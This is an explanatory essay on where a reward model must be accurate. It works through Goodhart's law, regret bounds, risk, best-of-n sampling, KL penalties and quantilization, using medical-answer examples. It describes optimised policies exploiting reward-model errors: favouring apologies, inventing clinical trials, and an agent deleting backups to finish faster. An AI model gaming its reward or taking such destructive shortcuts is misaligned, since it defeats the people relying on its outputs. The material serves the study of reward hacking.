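# Where a reward model must be accurate, and when errors about bad outcomes are harmless

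## The question and where it came from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, by how good people would judge them to be. Developers need one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, though people can usually say which of two answers is better. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so its answers score higher.

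The last step uses the score as an imperfect substitute for what people wanted, and any reward model will score some outputs incorrectly. Some of those mistakes could ruin the result, while others might make no difference. Which outputs does a reward model have to score correctly?

### Learning from comparisons

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer medical questions from the public. It gathers 10,000 questions, generates two answers to each, and pays doctors to mark the better one. In one question, someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. One answer just says yes. The other explains that the combination can be risky with some of these drugs, and suggests checking with a pharmacist. A doctor picks the second answer, and the pair goes into the training data with that answer labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

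The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the question and answer into a single number. Training ties these numbers to the doctors' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the doctors' actual choices as probable as possible.

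The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score changes no prediction. More importantly, the comparisons determine scores only for answers similar to the ones the doctors read. The reward model gives a score to any text, but its score for text unlike anything in its data is an extrapolation.

The true value function, u, measures how good each outcome is, which here means how good each answer is for the patient. A proxy, v, is any function that someone optimises in place of u. A reward model is a proxy learned from data, and it can differ from u because it extrapolates badly or because the doctors' judgements were wrong.

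### What optimisation does to the outputs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output. A language model is a policy, since for any question it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The base policy is the model before optimisation. In the example, it wrote the answers that the doctors compared. An optimiser is any process that searches for outputs with a high v.

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model itself. Reinforcement learning trains the language model over many rounds. In each round, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

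Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the base policy, and they usually measure how far the new policy has moved by its KL divergence from the base policy. To compute this, they sample answers from the new policy, divide each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often gives answers that the base policy hardly ever gave. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further on this measure than best-of-n does.

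Either way, people get different answers from the ones the doctors saw. Suppose that one base-policy answer in a thousand has a peculiarity that v scores above everything else. Best-of-100 returns such an answer about 10% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is an "exponential tilting" of the base policy. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(v/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. With λ = 1, a five-point lead over the other answers turns the one-in-a-thousand answer into roughly one in eight. With λ = 0.5, it makes up 96% of all answers.

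Rarer answers are more worrying. If the base policy gives a kind of answer only once in a million times, the doctors' 20,000 answers probably include no example of it, so v's score for it is a guess. At the weaker penalty, a guess that is ten points too high would make the trained policy give that kind of answer almost every time.

The visited distribution is how often each outcome occurs under the policy being optimised. Distribution shift is the difference between the outcomes in the reward model's training data and those it later scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it does so on the optimised policy's answers. A reward model could agree with the doctors on nearly every new pair from the base policy and still have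 a large gap. Stronger optimisation may move the policy further from the labelled answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore advises checking an optimised policy with independent tests, and not only with the reward model that trained it.

The errors that optimisation finds can be silly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which the optimiser exploited. The medical model might pick up the same fault. If the better answers in the doctors' pairs tended to open with "I'm sorry you're in pain", apology and quality went together in the data, and nothing in the data showed how good an answer consisting mostly of apology was.

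Over-optimisation happens when someone optimises a proxy past the point where true value starts to fall. Lambert separates it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores higher even on new questions, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted. Lambert cites a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised a policy against one model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Both reward models came from the same kind of data, so they could share faults that this test would not reveal.

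### Extremal Goodhart

The general worry is older than reward models. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and "Goodhart's law" now refers to several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted these into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Two involve someone intervening in a system or gaming a measure. The other two require only selection. A regulator who cannot observe a goal G accepts only states where a proxy M exceeds some threshold, and raising the threshold means optimising harder.

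If M is just G plus random noise, then picking states with a high M also favors states where the noise is high, so their G tends to be lower than their M. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. It affects every inexact measure, but in their simple model it is fairly benign, since states with a high M still have a higher G than average.

Extremal Goodhart is the variant that matters most for distribution shift. It occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to a region where the proxy's ordinary relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

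One is model insufficiency, where the proxy is too simple but its simplifications did no harm in the range where it was fitted. For example, answers in the doctors' pairs ran from 50 to 400 words, and the longer ones were better because they covered doses and warnings. A straight line fits that well, but it also gives a very high score to a 10,000-word answer that is too long for patients to finish.

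The other is a change in regime, where the proxy was right about the ordinary region but different rules apply outside it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate, so measured speed no longer reliably predicts damage in the strongest winds. A medical counterpart would be citations, which are a fair sign of an accurate answer while the base policy cites only well-known trials, but not once optimisation produces a policy that invents trials.

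Both failures happen in states where the proxy is high, because selection picks those states. Selection discards states where M is below the threshold, and the definition of extremal Goodhart, as applied to this kind of selection, does not require M to rank them accurately.

### Tyre's question and Wentworth's answer

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, who both write about AI alignment, is an unusually direct discussion of where a reward model must be accurate. Tyre had been rereading the "List of Lethalities", in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, gives reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Tyre could not see why item 20 was compelling. It holds that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so a model that learns their ratings faithfully learns an inaccurate description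 of what people want. If an AI perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards human operators assign, Yudkowsky wrote, "that kills them".

Tyre accepted that a reward model would inherit the raters' biases, and that an AI would learn to game it much as it would have gamed the raters. But he thought people would lose only some value, in the places where the reward model was wrong. He asked why a model that was slightly off, in a predictable direction, would be catastrophic.

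Wentworth thought the word "bias" was misleading, because it suggests ratings that are nearly right. In his view human ratings are spectacularly far from what people want in many situations. But on the general point he gave Tyre a good deal of ground. Goodhart's law, he said, "is about generalization, not approximation". A reward model need not be an exact copy of human values, and being a little off is fine, so long as it is "approximately-correct everywhere". (Thomas Kwa objected in the comments that even this asks too much.)

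Wentworth then added in brackets that there were "further loopholes". He said the approximation can sometimes be more wrong where both it and the actual value function assign very low value, depending on the environment and on how capable the optimiser is. He gave no argument or example for this, and it doesn't come up again in the dialogue. He also mentioned that some transformations of a value function leave it correct for practical purposes. A simple example is adding a constant to every score, which doesn't change the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

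Tyre questioned both halves of the rule. On approximation, he recalled that at twenty he had tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and had drifted towards light, quick books. This seemed to him an ordinary case of an imperfect measure, not a failure to generalise to some unusual region. Still, he agreed that the dangerous cases are those where the model is very wrong in some region because too few data points constrain it there.

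He pointed out that "everywhere" can exclude situations so unlikely that the model's scores for them don't matter. But he added that powerful AI will create options nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can say in advance which strange situations will arise, and the AI's values have to be right in those too. He concluded that, for practical purposes, the requirement "rounds up to" being roughly right everywhere.

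Later in the conversation, Tyre tried a different way of relaxing the demand. He imagined giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as camping trips and reading on a rainy day. The concept it learned would not match his own exactly, but perhaps it would differ only in ways that don't matter. He could accept an AI that favoured people running as computer emulations over biological ones, but he would be horrified if it favoured unconscious replicas going through the motions of having fun. Wentworth replied that an AI really aimed at such a concept might turn out all right. However, he expected training on ratings to aim it at the rating process instead, because wherever the two differed in training, pursuing high ratings would earn more reward.

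### Three candidate answers

The dialogue leaves three answers standing, and they ask for very different amounts of accuracy.

Taken literally, Wentworth's rule requires the reward model to be accurate everywhere, meaning that v must be close to u for every possible outcome, including those no policy has yet produced. For the medical model, the possible outcomes are all the texts that could serve as an answer.

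Tyre's remark about unlikely situations suggests that v need only be accurate on the visited distribution. An error about an outcome would then matter in proportion to how often the optimised policy produces that outcome. An absurd score for a 10,000-word answer does no harm if the policy never writes one. But the policy is optimised against v, so a high enough score can lead it to start writing such answers. A developer also cannot determine the visited distribution from the training data.

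Wentworth's loophole suggests the weakest requirement, that v be accurate only among good outcomes. Then v could be badly wrong in the low-value region, the outcomes that both u and v rate well below what the optimiser can reach. For example, one bad answer to the ibuprofen question might be gibberish, and another might be an instruction to double the dose of everything, which is far worse for the patient. If v ranks the instruction above the gibberish but puts both far below any sensible answer, an optimiser that can find a sensible answer will return neither.

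An outcome falls in this region only if both ratings are low. That excludes a dangerous answer that v scores highly and an excellent answer that v scores badly. Wentworth also attached conditions about the environment and the optimiser. These matter because if best-of-4 sampling draws four bad answers, it still returns one of them, and v's ranking of bad answers determines which one the patient reads.

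## Which errors can mislead a perfect optimiser

We can settle part of the disagreement between these three answers with arithmetic. A perfect optimiser returns the outcome with the highest v among all those it can reach. Its regret is the true value lost by following v instead of u. These definitions are enough to bound the regret and to identify which errors in v can increase it.

### A proxy that is close everywhere

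Suppose v is within some number ε of u for every outcome, so it never overrates or underrates anything by more than ε. Let x* be the outcome with the highest u, and let x̂ be the outcome with the highest v, which the optimiser returns. Then

u(x̂) ≥ v(x̂) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε.

The first step holds because v overrates x̂ by at most ε, the second because no outcome has a higher v than x̂, and the third because v underrates x* by at most ε. Regret is therefore at most 2ε.

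On a ten-point scale with ε = 0.5, the worst case is that v gives the same score of 8.5 to the best answer, worth 9, and to another answer worth 8. The optimiser may then return the worse answer and lose a full point. It can't lose more than that, however many answers it searches, because the proof doesn't depend on the number of answers. In this sense, Wentworth was right in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that approximation is harmless so long as it holds everywhere. Tyre's page count overrated light books by so much that no small ε covered the whole library, so it is not a counterexample.

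A single large error can make the bound weak, because ε is the size of the largest error on any text. If v is wrong by 50 points on one text and nearly perfect on all the others, the bound is 100 points.

The bound can also be far larger than the actual regret. If v is five points too high for every answer, then ε is 5 and the bound is 10, but the optimiser still makes the right choice. The same proof gives a tighter bound, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values of v − u. This difference is zero when the error is constant, so the constant that the Bradley–Terry formula does not determine is harmless.

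### Only two distributions matter

Most policies are random, so their true value is an average. Write E_π[u] for the average of u over the outcomes that a policy π produces. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average v, and let π be any rival. Then

E_π[u] − E_π̂[u]

= E_π[u − v] + (E_π[v] − E_π̂[v]) + E_π̂[v − u]

≤ E_π[u − v] + E_π̂[v − u].

The second line only adds and subtracts the averages of v. No policy has a higher average v than π̂, so the middle bracket can't be positive, and dropping it can't lower the total.

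Regret against a rival is at most the rival's average underestimate plus the chosen policy's average overestimate. Errors about outcomes that neither policy produces don't affect this bound. Only underestimates of the rival and overestimates of the chosen policy do harm. If v overestimates a rival that still loses, the rival is even worse than its score indicated. When v underestimates the policy it selects, people get a better result than the score indicated.

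*The reverse Goodhart problem*, an online essay about errors in this second, pleasant direction, points out that if some goal u falls behind the proxy v as optimisation proceeds, then the goal 2v − u moves ahead of v by the same amount. The error has changed sign, so optimising v harder keeps increasing the second goal. Commenters objected that this goal is contrived, because its definition already contains the proxy. For example, if the proxy is GDP and u is human flourishing, the second goal is twice GDP minus flourishing, which keeps rising with GDP if flourishing stalls but which nobody wants. A developer who picked a proxy because it matched people's judgements in the past has no reason to expect its errors to fall on the harmless side.

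The inequality also shows what is missing from the second candidate answer, that v need only be accurate on the visited distribution. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth supposes that true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and that the proxy counts only x because beauty is hard to measure. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best achievable state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a true value of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25.

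The regret is about 2.4. The proxy's score for the selected state is exactly right, because happiness is the only value left there. The loss comes entirely from the proxy undervaluing the rival, which it scores at 3.32 instead of 6.64. An auditor who checked only the outcomes the optimiser produced would therefore find no error.

Neth calls this regret "ideal proxy loss" and also defines "actual proxy loss", which compares the final state with the state people started from. With the same proxy and final state, someone who starts with x = y = 3 falls from 6 to 4.25, while someone who starts with x = y = 2 gains 0.25. A developer who compares an optimised language model with its base policy is measuring actual proxy loss, and may see an improvement even when ideal proxy loss is large.

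### The chosen policy is not known in advance

Unlike the rival's distribution, which may be hard to find but is fixed, the chosen policy's distribution depends on v, and therefore on v's errors. This makes the average overestimate much larger than one might expect from v's errors in general.

The same decomposition appears in the theory of offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn a policy from a fixed set of past data. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) split a learned policy's shortfall into three parts: the estimation error averaged over what the learned policy does, the estimation error averaged over what the best policy does, and the optimisation error, which is zero or negative when the learned policy always takes the highest-rated action. They call the first part "spurious correlation" because the learned policy and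 the estimation errors come from the same data.

The simplest case is a single choice among several actions, where the estimate for each action is the average of its observed rewards. Suppose one treatment is worth 1, and records from thousands of patients put its estimate almost exactly there. Ten other treatments are worth 0, and doctors have tried each on one patient, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Every estimate is right on average, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten worthless treatments looks better than the good one, in which case the optimiser picks a worthless treatment.

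The optimiser picks the treatment with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. The errors would average out to zero if the treatment were picked without looking at the estimates. More data on the good treatment wouldn't help, since its estimate is already right. Jin and colleagues propose pessimism, which lowers each estimate by a margin for its uncertainty.

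Theorists still split regret in this way. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) splits the regret of a learner whose costs may change from round to round into the learner's estimation error, the regret on the estimated costs, and the estimation error for the policy the learner is compared with. For learning from human preferences, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) has a step in which the reward model's error enters only as the difference between its averages under the current and previous policies, so a constant error cancels there too.

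A developer who checks v only on the base policy's answers doesn't learn how accurate v is on either of the two distributions in the inequality, unless the base policy is the rival.

### Four cases for a single outcome

For a perfect optimiser that picks one outcome, we can sort outcomes by whether u and v rate them high (close to the best that the optimiser can reach) or low (well below it). The examples are answers to the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets.

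| Proxy v | True value u | Example | Effect of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Two good answers that explain the risk | The optimiser may pick the slightly worse one, and the loss depends on the size of the errors |
| High | Low | A confident "yes, it's safe", with an invented trial as evidence | The optimiser exploits the error and returns this answer |
| Low | High | A correct warning in one sentence, which v marks down for being short | The optimiser misses the answer |
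| Low | Low | Gibberish, or advice to double every dose | None, since the optimiser returns neither |

When both ratings are high, the two-distribution inequality limits the loss. Suppose the best answer is worth 9 but v scores it 8.4, and another answer is worth 8 but v scores it 8.6. The optimiser returns the second answer and loses 1 point, which is within the limit of 1.2, the sum of the two scoring errors (0.6 + 0.6).

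An error in the bottom row can be much larger than an error of 0.6 among the good answers and still cause less regret. Suppose the advice to double every dose is truly worth −1000 and v scores it at −1, while gibberish is worth −5 and v scores it at −3. Then v ranks the two bad answers in the wrong order and is off by 999 points on one of them, so the 2ε bound allows a regret of nearly 2,000 points. But if there is a sensible answer with a score of 8.5, the actual regret is zero, because both bad answers score lower than that.

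An error can be harmful even when the answer's true value is low. The invented trial is worth very little, but it is the most dangerous answer in the table because v rates it highly. A developer can't tell which row an answer is in from v alone. A low score keeps the optimiser away from an answer, but whether that is good depends on u.

Everything in the bottom row assumes that the optimiser can bring about any single outcome with certainty and that at least one available outcome is good, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

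### Risk

Suppose an optimiser must choose between two options. The first is certain to be worth 0.5. The second has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1000. The only error in v is that it scores the catastrophe at −1.

v ranks the three outcomes correctly, with the catastrophe last. But it gives the gamble an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, so the optimiser takes it. The gamble's true average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000), or about −9. The regret is about 9.5, all of it caused by v's error about the catastrophe, even though both functions rate that outcome as poor.

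v can be far from correct about the catastrophe and still avoid this, because any score below −49 would lead the optimiser to choose the sure option. If the catastrophe had a probability of one in a thousand, the score would have to be below −499. Rarer catastrophes therefore need more accurate scores, until they are so rare (about one in 2,000 in this example) that the gamble is worth taking.

When each choice has a certain outcome, a reward model only has to rank the outcomes correctly, because the optimiser picks the one at the top. Changing the gaps between scores doesn't affect that choice if the order stays the same. It can affect a choice between gambles, because the optimiser compares average scores, which depend on the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles, one with an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4, and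 the other with an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

Comparing gambles requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are in value, and a person's preferences between gambles can be used to measure this. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they like the lottery as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three-quarters, Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on this idea, showing that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet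 certain consistency conditions can be described as maximising the average of some utility function. The preferences determine that function except for its zero and its unit.

This also specifies which transformations leave a value function correct for practical purposes, a point Wentworth mentions in passing. When outcomes are certain, any transformation that keeps their order leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but when outcomes are uncertain, only adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number are guaranteed to do so. A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* made the same observation about agents that maximise V, log V and e^V, which all act alike unless outcomes are uncertain. Suppose these agents can choose between a sure value of 20 and a coin flip between 1 and 100. The agent that maximises V takes the flip, which averages 50.5. The agent that maximises log V takes the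 sure 20, because log 20 is about 3.0 and the flip's average log is 2.3.

Neth finds a similar gradation even without uncertainty. We only need to know which state is best to say that maximising a proxy misses it. We need an ordering of states to say that it leaves people worse off than they were, and magnitudes to say how much they lose.

Reward models learned from comparisons can miss how much worse one answer is than another. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other. If doctors prefer a sensible answer to gibberish 99% of the time, and to a lethal answer 99% of the time, both fitted gaps are about 4.6 points. The doctors may think the lethal answer is hundreds of times worse than gibberish, but the comparisons record only which answer they preferred.

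Hand-written reward functions can be just as bad. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to teach cars to drive. One of its checks uses indifference points, the levels of risk at which a reward function rates a gamble and a safe alternative equally. In the example above, the true indifference point is a catastrophe in about one try in 2,000, while for v it is one in four. The driving rewards were worse. Even the most risk-averse of those tested would rate as acceptable a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Most of the reward functions also failed a check of ranking alone, so magnitudes weren't the only problem.

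### Guessing as a gamble

A language model takes this kind of gamble whenever it answers a question without being able to determine whether the answer is right. If it could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it would give only the right ones, and a grader's scores for wrong answers would make no difference. When it can't, it has to choose between gambling and saying "I don't know".

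Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under any such grading, some guess always beats abstaining, whatever the model believes about which answers are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that the best strategy is never to abstain. These benchmarks score correct answers properly, and their only error is to give a confident falsehood the same score as an admission of ignorance.

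Correcting the ranking wouldn't be enough. If a wrong answer lost 0.01 of a point, abstaining would rank above being wrong, as it should, but guessing would still have a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right was above 1%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with an explicit penalty for wrong answers. For a chosen threshold τ, a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores zero. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − τ on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than τ. Every threshold between zero and one ranks a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but a model that is 50% sure should answer at τ = 0.1 and abstain at τ = 0.9. The rule provides only the incentive, and the model still needs some estimate of p.

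Changing these numbers changes what models do. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training several models with an added reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

A reward model that scores whole answers can avoid part of this problem. If the doctors know that "yes, take it" harms one patient in a hundred, they can mark that answer down, so its score already includes the risk and the optimiser doesn't have to average over patients. This helps only as far as the doctors judge the odds and the harm correctly. It doesn't help a planner that predicts consequences and scores each of them separately, or a training process that grades each answer by its outcome.

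### Sums over time

Errors about poor outcomes can also add up. In the usual reinforcement learning set-up, each step earns a reward, and the policy is trained to maximise the total.

Suppose a software agent can finish a job quickly by deleting three backups, or more slowly without deleting any. The quick path earns 10 before counting the deletions, and the slow path is worth 5. Each deletion is truly worth −50, but v scores it at −1. The quick path therefore scores 10 − 3 = 7, which beats 5, so the optimiser takes it. The quick path's true value is 10 − 150 = −140, so the regret is 5 − (−140) = 145.

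The optimiser would refuse any single deletion offered on its own, so v's scores for deleting backups would seem right. It accepts three deletions because v's penalty for each is too small and they lead to something good. Errors likewise add up along a path in the formula that Jin and colleagues derive, so three overestimates of 49 allow a regret of up to 147.

As with the gamble, v could have been very wrong and still led to the right choice. A score of −2 per deletion would have been enough, because the quick path would then have scored 4. But if finishing the job quickly earned 100, each deletion would have to score below about −32. How wrong v can safely be about a bad step depends on what the step leads to, which the person labelling the step may not know.

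Small bonuses can add up in the same way as small penalties. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on driving and found that at least 13 rewarded behaviour thought to accompany good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or passing other vehicles. They warn that strong optimisation can produce policies that collect more of these rewards but incur large losses elsewhere.

The gamble and the backups have the same explanation. In both cases the bad outcome belongs in the bottom row of the table, but the optimiser chooses between whole gambles or whole paths. The gamble and the quick path belong in the second row, because their proxy value is high and their true value is low. The table is correct when applied to the options the optimiser chooses between, but applying it to parts of those options can make an error that loses 145 points look harmless.

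### When every option is bad

If a patient has already swallowed a dangerous overdose, even the best answer leads to a bad outcome. Suppose the best answer sends the patient to hospital for an unpleasant treatment. Its true value is −20, and the reward model v scores it at −2. Another answer tells the patient to sleep it off. Its true value is −1000, but v scores it at −1. The optimiser returns the second answer because v scores it higher, and loses 980 points of true value.

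In the table, "low" means well below what the optimiser can reach. The trip to hospital is the best answer available, so it counts as a good outcome, however bad it is. The advice to sleep it off is truly low, but v gives it the highest score, so it belongs in the second row. A developer who decided that v could be inaccurate for anything below zero would have been mistaken here.

The line between low and high therefore depends on the question. "I can't tell from this, please ask a pharmacist" is a poor answer to a simple question about ibuprofen, when a good explanation is available, but it may be the best answer to a question that leaves out which tablets the patient takes. A reward model's errors about unhelpful but safe answers could be harmless for thousands of questions and then change which answer the optimiser chooses on the next one.

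### An optimiser that misses the good answers

The optimiser may also fail to find a good answer that exists. Suppose 90% of the base policy's answers to a hard question are poor. Best-of-4 sampling draws four poor answers 66% of the time and has to return one of them. With 64 samples, all are poor only 0.1% of the time.

Suppose that 1% of answers are dangerous, 89% are poor but harmless, and 10% are good. Suppose also that v correctly ranks the good answers highest, but ranks the dangerous answers above the harmless poor ones. Best-of-n then returns a dangerous answer whenever it draws at least one dangerous answer and no good ones, which happens with probability 0.9^n − 0.89^n.

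| Samples | All poor or dangerous | Returns a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 66% | 2.9% |
| 16 | 19% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 0.06% |

A little optimisation makes dangerous answers more common. Best-of-4 nearly triples their rate, and it takes about 32 samples to bring the rate back down to the base policy's. This increase comes entirely from an error in the low-value region. If v ranked the dangerous answers last, best-of-4 would return one only when all four samples were dangerous, which happens once in a hundred million tries. Most patients still benefit from best-of-4, since it raises the chance of a good answer from 10% to 34%. Whether that benefit is worth the added risk again depends on magnitude, specifically on how bad the dangerous answers are.

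A trained policy can have the same weakness. With a KL penalty, even the ideal policy gives low-scoring answers some probability. Suppose 99% of the base policy's answers are worth 1, and v scores them correctly. The other 1% are worth −1000, but v scores them at −1. At a penalty strength of λ = 1, training reduces the share of terrible answers from 1% to about 0.14%, but the policy's average true value is still below zero. If v had scored the terrible answers at −1000, training would have almost eliminated them.

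### The exact conditions

All this makes it possible to say exactly when Wentworth's loophole holds. Let an option be whatever the optimiser chooses between, with any chances and later steps included in its value. Let L be a set of options about which v may be badly wrong. Suppose that

- the optimiser returns the option with the highest v among those it can reach;
- it can reach some option g, outside L, that v scores above everything in L;
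- g is also truly at least as good as everything in L;
- outside L, v is within ε of u.

Then regret is at most 2ε, however wrong v is about L. The option that the optimiser returns must score at least as high as g, so it isn't in L. No option in L is truly better than g, so excluding L doesn't lower the true value of the best available option. The original proof therefore applies to the options outside L.

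If an optimiser may stop up to δ short of the highest available score, everything in L must score more than δ below g, and the limit on regret becomes 2ε + δ. Best-of-4 sampling in the example above doesn't meet this condition, because it often stops far short of the highest score.

The scores v gives on L can be very wrong, but they must all stay below v(g). Suppose a reward model gives unpredictable scores to strange text. Even though strange text is usually worthless, the model fails this condition if it gives just one worthless text a score of v(g) or higher.

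Wentworth said that the loophole depends on the kind of environment and on how capable the optimiser is. The environment determines whether bad outcomes come with good ones, through chance or through a sequence of steps, and whether a good option exists. The optimiser's capability determines whether it finds that option.

However, greater capability makes some errors more likely to matter. Going from 4 samples to 64 cuts the chance of drawing only poor answers from 66% to 0.1%, which makes errors about poor answers almost irrelevant. But it also raises the chance of drawing a one-in-a-thousand answer that v wrongly scores above everything else, from 0.4% to 6%.

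## Limits on how far the optimiser moves

The conditions for Wentworth's loophole concern v's score for every outcome the optimiser can reach, and nobody can check all of those. But a developer can check v on a sample of the base policy's answers by asking doctors how good they are. Several theorems turn this measurement into a guarantee about the optimised policy, and all of them rely on a limit on how much more probable the optimiser can make any outcome.

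### A cap on every probability

Suppose the optimised policy π gives no answer more than C times the probability it has under the base policy π₀. Then any quantity that is never negative has an average under π of at most C times its average under π₀. The size of v's error is such a quantity, so

E_π|v − u| ≤ C · E_π₀|v − u|.

If v is off by 0.1 points on average for the base policy's answers and C is 4, then v is off by at most 0.4 points on average for the optimised policy's answers. This limits the overestimate in the two-distribution inequality, even if nobody knows in advance which policy v's errors will favour.

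Best-of-n sampling has a built-in cap of C = n. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of getting the answer in one draw.

Suppose 1% of the base policy's answers are bad but v gives them the top score. Best-of-n returns a bad answer whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. That is 4% at n = 4, 47% at n = 64 and over 99.99% at n = 1,000. The cap is almost exact at n = 4, but it rises to 64% at n = 64 and rules out nothing at n = 1,000.

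The cap also applies to good answers. If the base policy gives a brilliant answer once in a million tries, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million. So this kind of guarantee is most useful when the base policy is already fairly good.

The bound also counts harmless errors. Suppose one base-policy answer in a thousand is the advice to double every dose, with the same 999-point error as before. This adds about one point to v's average error over the base policy's answers, so the bound on the average error of the answers best-of-64 returns rises by about 64 points. Yet best-of-64 would almost never return this advice. The average over the base policy's answers doesn't depend on how v ranks them, so it can't distinguish an error in the low-value region from one that the optimiser will exploit.

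### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed an optimiser, the quantilizer, around such a cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced the proposal and quoted her example of what can go wrong without a cap, in which an agent told to win money on the stock market has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The quantilizer ranks the base policy's outcomes by v and samples at random from the top fraction q, which makes each outcome in that fraction 1/q times as likely, so the cap is 1/q. With q = 0.1, each outcome in the best-scoring tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the optimiser discards the rest.

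Taylor's guarantee covers harms that v leaves out. If true value equals v minus a hidden harm that is never negative and averages k under the base policy, then the hidden harm averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) restates this result and a companion theorem that no other policy with the same cap has a better guarantee. If we know nothing else about the hidden harm, all of it could fall on the outcomes whose probability the policy has raised most, so the best we can do is maximise average v within the cap, as the quantilizer does. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work, since RLHF's KL penalty already keeps a policy near its base.

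*When to use quantilization* suggests that k would be small if the base policy imitates the people who write the reward function. They may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out the mistakes that they often make themselves, so the forgotten failures will be rare in the base policy.

The guarantee depends on v never being too low by very much. Carey showed that if v can underrate outcomes without limit, the only policy with any guarantee is the base policy itself. This is because underestimates can hide overestimates in an average. Suppose v underrates 90% of the demonstrations by one point and overrates the other 10% by nine. Its average error is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might return only the overrated ones. (The first bound in this section doesn't have this problem, because it averages the sizes of the errors, which can't cancel.)

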